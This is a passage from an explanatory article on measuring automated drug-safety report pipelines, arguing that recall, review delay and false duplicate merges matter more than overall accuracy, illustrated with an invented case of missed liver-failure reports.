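Companies often judge a pipeline by throughput (the number of reports it processes) and overall accuracy, but neither shows whether it is losing important reports. In the triage example, the classifier handles 90.4% of reports correctly, but a program that labelled every report non-urgent would be right 95% of the time and find no urgent reports. Accuracy is even more misleading for duplicate detection. Norén points out on Drug Safety Matters that a program that never finds a duplicate will have extremely high accuracy.

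The following measures relate more directly to patients.

| Measure | How to obtain it | What a bad result means |
|---|---|---|
| Recall by event type, separately for new drugs | Weighted samples and planted reports | Reports of a particular harm go unread |
| Days from receipt until an expert reads a serious case, including the slowest 5% | Timestamps, with planted reports as a check | Urgent cases wait while patients keep taking the drug |
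| Days of delay added before a signal appears | Replay of past signals | More patients are injured before anyone investigates |
| False merges as a share of all merges, separately for serious cases with new drugs | Comparison of both original documents | Patients disappear from the count |
| Correct judgements that reviewers change to wrong ones | Records of the first judgement, the software's answer and the final decision | The human check is failing |

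An organisation should measure the same things for its human process. Otherwise it can't tell whether an added delay or a false merge rate of 5% is worse than what it had before. Norén argues that the comparison should be with people in real working conditions, who get hungry, bored and distracted.

In the invented case, the pipeline mishandled four of the new drug's 400 reports, so it was 99% accurate. But only four of the eight liver failures were available for screening under the right term, a recall of 50%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for that recall runs from about 16% to 84%. To get a more precise figure, a company would need to combine results for severe events across all its new drugs, or plant enough test reports to measure each kind of event separately.
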